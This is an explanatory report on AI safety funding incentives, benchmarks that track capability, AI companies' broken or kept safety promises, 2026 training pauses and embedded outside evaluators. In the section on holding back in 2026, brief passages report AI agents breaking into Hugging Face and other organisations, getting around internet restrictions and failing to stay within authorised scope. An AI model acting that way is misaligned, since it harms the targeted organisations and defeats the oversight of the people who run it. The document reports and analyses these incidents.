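Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the field's largest funder and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, compares it with other funders:

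| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
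| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the expected total, so a researcher who wants to stay in the field has a strong reason to learn what it likes. Many of these figures are the digest's best guesses, however, and some money appears in more than one row. The digest's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving also covers a different set of grants from the organisation's own figure.

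The safety label can also bring computing credits, mentors and places at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a track for datasets and benchmarks, so a new safety test can become a publication, and publications help researchers get jobs. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, advertises a fellowship at the funder Coefficient Giving in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The funder looks for general skills such as good judgment, as well as co-authorship of relevant papers, earlier places on safety mentorship programmes and work at a safety organisation. Fellows get about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker, so people who did well in work labelled as safety go on to help decide who else gets funding. Anthropic pays outside researchers to spend several months on safety projects with its staff, and has hired some of them afterwards.

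### What an application asks for

Applying for a safety research grant can take very little work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, and applicants could expect an answer within two weeks. For small grants, a research plan, a budget and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision.

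The UK AI Security Institute ran a more formal competition, the Alignment Project, funded by governments, charities and companies. Under the institute's *How to apply*, assessors judge whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert called a research sponsor, and then a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, for a total of £27 million.

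About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was £450,000, so an average application was worth about £34,000. That is a good return on a few days' writing. A computer scientist who works on program verification, for example, loses little by explaining how it bears on alignment. The explanation may be true and useful, since the institute wanted ideas from other fields. But in the simple model, s is tiny and R is large, which attracts applicants whether or not their work lowers risk.

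Open competitions may be getting rarer as the money grows. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described plans for a second round of the Alignment Project. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 and moved staff towards finding projects itself. It still accepts applications for training, mentoring and events at any time.

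Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety research. Speed helps good projects, but a grantmaker with less time to examine a proposal has to rely more on the applicant's reputation, which favors people whom other safety researchers already know.

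### Why quick results win

Suppose a researcher has an 18-month grant and two possible projects. The first has an 80% chance of raising a score on a safety test and lowering some risk by 1 unit. The second has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem and lowering the risk by 100 units. On average, the second project would lower the risk by 5 units and the first by 0.8. The researcher still has a good reason to choose the first, because it is much more likely to produce a result to show when the grant runs out.

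A funder can spread the risk over many projects. If it backs 40 of the hard ones, it has an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average it reduces risk by 200 units instead of 32. However, 38 of its grantees would typically have nothing to show, and the funder would need expert judgment to distinguish those who tried something difficult from those who did very little, whereas anyone can check whether a score went up.

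Ordinary grant rules sensibly protect money, but they also favour a new benchmark over a theory that may not exist, because researchers can predict a benchmark's milestones much more easily. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, and only after researchers report on agreed milestones. Coefficient Giving said it would judge proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting mainly on their chance of success and on how much they could improve important decisions.

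Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. Proposals in three areas had to meet a higher standard, and applicants who were choosing between areas were encouraged to avoid those three. Two of them were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that present methods might fail on systems far more capable than humans and that the solution seemed to need fundamental research. It also acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

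It is uncertain how much of the money went to measurement. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that uses AI to check its claims, cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong which found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis covered only $28 million of recorded grants, about a sixth of what the funder says it committed that year to a broader category. The funder's recent large grants also include harder work, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

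### What safety scores measure

The main evidence that an improved safety score may mean little comes from *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and others, mostly at the Center for AI Safety. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics and reading. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used each model's score on it as a measure of general capability.

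Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the rankings matched. It is 100% when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

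| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −31.4% |
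| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical acts in text-based games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. A company can raise those scores just by training a larger model, and a safety researcher who works on those benchmarks may be solving a problem that would have gone away anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same team, advised safety researchers to choose problems that larger models don't solve.

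The choice of metric can affect whether a comparison measures calibration or mostly accuracy. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and lower is better. A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An overconfident model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had one of 20.1%. The Brier score is fair for comparing two techniques on a single model, but using it to compare different models mostly measures accuracy.

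The paper also reports that norms about the proper use of benchmarks have little effect. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes an easier set of questions meant only for comparison, and more capable models score higher on them. Google DeepMind still reported results on that set as a measure of safety.

A high correlation doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead or that the quality being tested is unimportant, and a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good. The sample of 26 models is also small. If the models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to nearly 70%, although a measured 80% would almost certainly reflect a high true value. The findings of strong correlation are therefore more reliable than the 40% dividing line. Hendrycks also helped create ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that did badly, so the method didn't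 simply favour his own work.

#### Later studies

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and compared those that claim to test the same thing. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar ways. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often gave rankings that were unrelated or even somewhat opposed. The paper doesn't attribute this to poor construction, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. But this means a researcher can report whichever "bias" test a model passes.

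*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were safe. Across 20 models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with a combined measure of accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed. The second correlation was 0.85 when the study covered only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also disappeared when the number of models rose from 7 to 18. Ren and his co-authors used more models than that, but some conclusions drawn from only a handful of models will probably be wrong.

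*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes capability tests, which measure how well a model does a task, from safety tests, which are meant to assess how much harm it could do. That harm also depends on the model's users and setting. Judged by potential harm, GPT-5 could be less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help design a weapon. A safety score could rise even as the danger rises, and funders cannot observe how many catastrophes a project prevented.

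### Impact statements

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" to the question about social impacts.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that a sample of the 2020 statements varied in how specific they were. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected all of the statements in *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a project. Readers can learn little about an author from a statement that everybody must write and that a careless author can produce as easily as a careful one.

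In a comment on the 2022 forum post *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks proposed a questionnaire for safety papers, called an x-risk sheet, that asks how the work reduces existential risk. Another commenter compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students adjust just before a deadline to get approval. The commenter quoted a completed sheet for a paper on forecasting. The sheet justified the work by saying that forecasts could help political leaders make decisions, a benefit so general that nearly any AI paper could claim it.

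One of Hendrycks's employees replied that without the sheet, the same researchers would privately make the same claim to funders and adjust it for each listener. A written version gives critics something to attack. The employee wanted sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety money, so that other researchers wouldn't have to invent a connection. In the simple model, this would raise p only if reviewers read the sheets and challenge weak answers.

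### Company money and access

AI companies also pay for outside safety research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's funding, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are also backers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying its money would not "influence the existing process" of selection. But the institute's rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI may have chosen not to use that power, and the independent panel limits any one backer's influence.

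The evidence that sponsors influence results is stronger in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed studies of drug and medical device research and found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the difference. AI safety grants may not have the same effect, since research on alignment theory doesn't test the sponsor's product. The comparison fits better when a company pays for an evaluation of its own model.

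Access to models probably matters more than money. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. University researchers who want to study the newest models depend on what the developers let them see. They can send a closed model questions but usually can't examine its internal workings or training data, so they tend to study behaviour visible from outside or use open models. Computing credits reduce the cost of this work but don't change what the company discloses.

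Some philanthropic funders also have financial ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends largely on OpenAI's value, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. A group with several funders can more easily risk displeasing one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes how FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised money in 2025 from several philanthropies and from a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

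### Work that looks like a contribution

Researchers can mislead themselves as well as their funders. In a comment on the same forum post, MathiasKB described leaving a well-paid job for a traineeship in AI policy at the European Parliament. The commenter had been looking for "something which looks like contributing to AI safety" and had only a strained account of how the work would make AI safer. Most people the commenter met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes, often justifying their jobs by indirect benefits such as gaining skills or reaching a position of influence.

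This is one person's memory and impression of colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is useful because the commenter had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. The commenter also gave up income, which is normally a sign of sincerity, and was sincere, but the sacrifice didn't make the work effective.

Another commenter objected that people apply this suspicion too widely, because indirect effects are often very large. MathiasKB had used plastic-straw bans as a comparison, but critics object to those bans because straws are a tiny part of the environmental problem, and policy is not a tiny part of the AI problem. A trainee may learn enough in two years to write a useful law in the third, but may also keep putting off the useful work.

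### The funders' case

Funders know about these incentives. Both Open Philanthropy and the UK institute used specialist reviewers, who can often recognise a capability project presented as safety research. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, and puts impact ahead of spending money. The UK institute reviews a final report from each project to check whether the researchers achieved the agreed outcomes. That review can reveal that work wasn't done, but it can't show whether the agreed outcomes lowered any risk.

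Prizes can reward discoveries that an ordinary grant might not, such as unflattering results about AI models. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Eleven entries won small prizes and none won the larger ones. Google researchers then tested bigger models and found that performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks. Researchers are advised to work on problems that scale won't solve, but this contest suggests that they often guess wrong about which problems those are.

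Funders also have good reason not to be too strict about who counts as a safety researcher. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce useful work. Suppose a funder gives ten newcomers $100,000 each, and seven of them return to their old subject when the money runs out. The three who stay have cost about $333,000 each, which is cheap if they work on safety for a decade. A stricter test of commitment would have excluded some of the seven, but it might also have excluded the three, who had no record in the field when they applied. The funder would lose more by being lenient at renewal, if it renewed all ten grants because everyone had published something with "safety" in the title.

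## What companies did when safety promises became expensive

AI companies made many of their best-known safety promises in 2023 and 2024, often about models that did not exist yet. By 2025 and 2026, keeping those promises could mean holding back a flagship model while rivals released theirs. In a simple economic model, a company that acts only on profit breaks a promise once keeping it costs more than the company expects to lose by breaking it. The companies' choices are therefore some evidence of how much they expect to lose by breaking promises.

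### Promises that companies missed or weakened

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually exact pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. The pledge didn't cover the chips OpenAI kept buying afterward, so if its supply grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the total. Even so, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the alignment team, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI could use the chips the team didn't get to train or run products, and outsiders couldn't see who was using them. OpenAI never published how much the team had received.

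OpenAI weakened a different kind of promise in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to let it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning is that holding back one model protects the public less once a similar model is on sale. That is true of some dangers, but two unguarded models can still do more harm than one. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

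Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its original commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But many readers took the promise as binding, and some of them may have joined or praised the company because of it. Anthropic withdrew the promise publicly instead of breaking it in secret, which gave critics an easy target but also let recruits and legislators update their opinion of the company.

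The new policy came with a roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one specific goal, to build a system that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February with a target date of 1 January 2027. By its own assessment, it met the goal early, marking it complete on 6 October 2026 after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Missing the goal would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model, so it is much easier to keep than the promise to pause.

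Google and xAI missed promises that were even easier to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment to transparency. xAI's framework of February 2025 was a draft that covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but didn't publish it until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it also published in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't shared the results at the time.

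Finishing a report on time would have delayed either company by a few weeks at most. The late reports suggest that both expected to lose almost nothing by missing the deadline. Both published after outsiders complained that the reports were missing, which anyone could see.

### How researchers scored the promises

The most systematic check on the White House commitments of 2023 is the 2025 study that found no published evaluations of Scale AI's own product. The study scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the eight commitments did not include the computing pledge it had missed. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

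Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, so a company that scores zero for security may still be protecting its models. It could still let an auditor confirm that the defences exist.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still reach only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

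These scores are for documents, and a company can follow a weak framework faithfully or ignore a strong one. But a company whose framework has no threshold for pausing has few commitments it could break, so vague promises make its record look better than it is.

### Safety staff and safety messages

Spending would be harder to misrepresent than a policy, but the companies publish little about what they spend on safety. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished used staff numbers instead. The companies declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

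Glass.ai counted generously in some ways, including temporary safety fellows and bug bounty participants, but it probably missed staff whose profiles give little detail about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risk, because safety is part of all its key teams. That objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds a filter against misuse may have an ordinary engineering title, but for the same reason outsiders can't check the claim. If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, the share would still be only about 10%. The count also doesn't measure computing power, which OpenAI's safety team complained of lacking.

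Companies were also hiring people to describe their safety work. In August 2026, Marketing Brew reported that OpenAI had advertised for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" to write about what its safety efforts achieved. Anthropic wanted someone to explain the "transformative potential of safe AI" to large companies, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, wanted a manager to handle messages on subjects such as security and copyright. Three adverts don't show how much the companies spend on communication compared with research. The work may still be useful, since good reporting helps outsiders check a company's claims, and OpenAI wanted someone who could also explain the remaining uncertainties. The Anthropic job is closer to marketing because its audience is buyers.

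### Holding back in 2026

Companies restrained themselves more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Some of this restraint was costly, but in several cases an accident had already made it costly to continue as before.

| What the company did | What had already happened | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered its Mythos-class models only to selected partners from February to June | No known incident or government order | By its own account, a large part of a lead of several months |
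| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Weeks of training |
| Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Weeks of training and some product work |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | It cited safety and security concerns | Not disclosed |
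| OpenAI paused training and other tool use for its most capable models in September | An agent got around its internet restrictions | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | A flagship release |
| Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

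#### After an incident

OpenAI's summer pauses are the closest thing to a safety framework working as written. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in its framework, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. But three weeks earlier, it had become public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Carrying on unchanged after such an attack risks lawsuits, official investigations and a repeat, so stopping for two weeks may be the cheaper choice. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters relayed from the Wall Street Journal, is better evidence of restraint because the company acted on its own test results. But California's attorney general was already investigating OpenAI, so it had good reason to expect trouble if the model misbehaved.

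*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, paused new product features, and set security criteria that each team had to meet before its members returned to their old jobs. Counting those engineers as safety staff would have more than doubled Glass.ai's figure for the company, at least temporarily. Axios also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

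Meta's delay is the hardest to judge. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg cited it while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay may have been a careful decision, but it was also a convenient example for his argument.

#### Without an incident

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any known accident forced it to. Washington made the company suspend its most advanced models only in June, so that order can't explain the earlier months of restriction. Dario Amodei said the wait gave many companies time to secure their systems before models that are good at hacking became widely available. Constantin (2026) notes in *I take responsibility*, a report in The Next Web, that by October Anthropic was describing a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, Anthropic was alone, or nearly alone,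 in having such a capable model for only part of 2026, and it kept Mythos from most customers for four months of that time. The delay cost Anthropic less than four months of sales, however, because an early release could have led to attacks for which people would have blamed the company.

The November delay did not follow an incident either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic could make about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it made in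 12 weeks then.

Anthropic said it would use the time to improve its models' alignment and protect them from theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it had also delayed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and restricted internal use of another during testing.

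*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough to begin. The post points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October, as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there could bring lawsuits, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did move something. The prospectus presented the delay as a possible loss, but a month later Amodei presented it as leadership.

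Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, which added roughly $190 billion to the value of the shares already issued. The delay can't explain much of the rise, because investors had known about it for a month. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Still, the six-week delay does not seem to have hurt the share price, which helps a chief executive who wants to delay again.

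Anthropic's position on rivals changed over the same period. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI said that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In September, Infobae observed that slowing down still depended on the industry, the American government and foreign rivals. In November, Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for any of them.

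Anthropic still did less on its own than it wants all developers to do together. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic began an experiment with a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for alignment, security and safety work, and it decides which research counts as safety. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a rough measure of how much caution the company thinks is practical while its rivals don't wait at all.

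### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The nine actions that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed in October 2026 led to a public argument with Amodei about whether Anthropic pays for its principles. Calvin was responding to the company's defence of its draft federal bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, reprinted the list and Amodei's entire reply. This table sets Calvin's items beside Amodei's answers:

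| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call for a slower pace |
| The February 2026 policy without a unilateral pause, and a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on internal use | The company needed the flexibility |
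| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed misconfigured tests for its models' break-ins, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Calvin added that Anthropic's employees would have condemned the same nine acts if OpenAI had done them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). This test is useful because it changes only the company's reputation, not the acts. Anthropic's staff might answer that they know things about their employer that they don't know about OpenAI, but the public can't check that knowledge.

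Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Besides holding back Mythos, they included supporting California's SB 53, arguing in June that government should be able to block models, refusing the Pentagon's terms, publishing long reports on risk and giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Three others were new to many readers:

- filters against biological misuse that are strict enough to annoy biologists
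- support for controls on exporting chips to China, although some of Anthropic's partners oppose them
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries

The filters are probably his best example. Suppose users ask a million biology questions a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless questions. Amodei said that Anthropic had tried for months to reduce such errors and that competitors sometimes use its strictness to sell their own models. Outsiders can compare how strict the filters are by asking several companies' models the same questions. A careless company would have little reason to copy the filters, because they drive away customers every day and mainly benefit the public.

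Anthropic's support for export controls is less clear evidence of a commitment to safety, because the controls also slow down its Chinese competitors. Its ban on Chinese-controlled customers gives up sales but may also make it harder for rivals to train their models on Claude's answers, though Amodei says this copying isn't a major commercial threat. A rich company can afford to give away shares whether or not it is careful about safety.

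Mowshowitz accepted that the nine decisions came at substantial cost, and denied that any were "nefarious schemes". He thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic's decision, in ways that were not always public. He didn't say which cases, so readers can't check that judgment either. If he is right, the cost is weaker evidence of what the company would do when it had a free choice.

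The two lists also measure different things. Calvin's shows that Anthropic puts most of its money and effort into building more powerful AI as fast as it can, while Amodei's shows where the company did something a purely commercial rival would not have done. Both can be accurate, because a company can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on racing and also turn away customers for the sake of safety. Comparing the number of items, nine on each list, therefore doesn't settle the matter.

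Amodei and Calvin disagree most about the race itself. Amodei believes Anthropic influences other companies far more from the frontier, so he can see chips and computing deals as part of the safety strategy, while Calvin sees them as the race that the strategy is supposed to restrain. On Amodei's view, almost any expansion is compatible with caution, so it is hard to test the strategy by looking at spending. Anthropic's choices when safety conflicts with keeping its lead are a fairer test. Holding back Mythos and delaying training count in its favour, while dropping the promise to pause counts against it.

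### Which promises held

The promises that became public tests differ in how exact they were, who could check them and whether they depended on rivals.

| Promise | How exact | Who could check | Depended on rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Very | Insiders | No | Missed, according to Fortune's sources |
| Anthropic's pause if safeguards fell behind | Fairly, but Anthropic judged the trigger | Mostly insiders | Only through its right to revise | Withdrawn |
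| xAI's revised framework within three months | Very | Anyone | No | About three months late |
| Safety reports from Google and xAI | Vague on timing | Anyone | No | Late |
| Anthropic's system for finding jailbreaks | Very | Insiders | No | Met early, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Fairly | The evaluators | No | Begun, with less access than promised |

Companies did not always keep exact promises. OpenAI set a number and a deadline for its computing pledge and apparently missed it by a wide margin, because only its own staff could see the chips. When anyone could see that a promise was overdue, companies tended to eventually deliver, though late, as xAI did with its framework. Visibility seems to have helped more with repairing breaches than with preventing them. This fits the simple model, in which p can be high but the company still loses little if L is small.

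Embedded evaluators are a partial exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outsiders the real access this promise required. thezvi thinks the promise has not entirely survived, since the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Protecting those secrets is a legitimate reason for some limits on access, but the limits also reduce how much the evaluators can find.

A promise to slow down if everyone else does is very hard to break, because a company can wait for its rivals indefinitely. The promise can still be sincere, and in the race models it may be the only one a profit-seeking company can keep. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, by contrast, a rival's conduct can release the company from a promise it made alone. In both cases, outsiders learn little about the company until its rivals act.

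In 2026, companies usually held back after an accident or a bad test result rather than because of a promise, and they decided for themselves how long to stop. The record is incomplete because outsiders rarely hear about promises that companies kept quietly or broke unnoticed. Six promises are also too few to show how much each feature of a promise matters, especially since the ones that were easiest to check also required companies to give up the least.

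Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. That would be the most expensive promise to keep. It has no threshold, and it depends on what the company's leaders believe when they would have the most to lose by stopping. thezvi doubts that they would recognise the moment, and outsiders currently can't tell whether it has arrived.

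## What raises the cost of an empty safety claim

An empty safety claim loses its advantage over a real one when pL, the chance of exposure times the resulting loss, exceeds C, the cost of the safety work. Outsiders can discourage empty claims by catching them more often or punishing them more severely. They can also reward results that only real care produces, such as fewer accidents, which in effect lowers C. General admiration doesn't help, because empty claims earn it too.

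### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to raise p. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei offered them a desk at Anthropic, a badge, company computers and permissions like those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could black out sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, but those supervisors work for the government, so the bank can't choose them or end the arrangement.

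Conrad Stosz of the evaluation laboratory Transluce told the Associated Press that month that it was "a little ambiguous" what the term meant, and wondered whether evaluators would get enough access without giving up their independence. He chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter on 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter called for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk work, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also called for protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if the findings are unflattering.

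The terms that followed vary widely, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model designs | Needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. |
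| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

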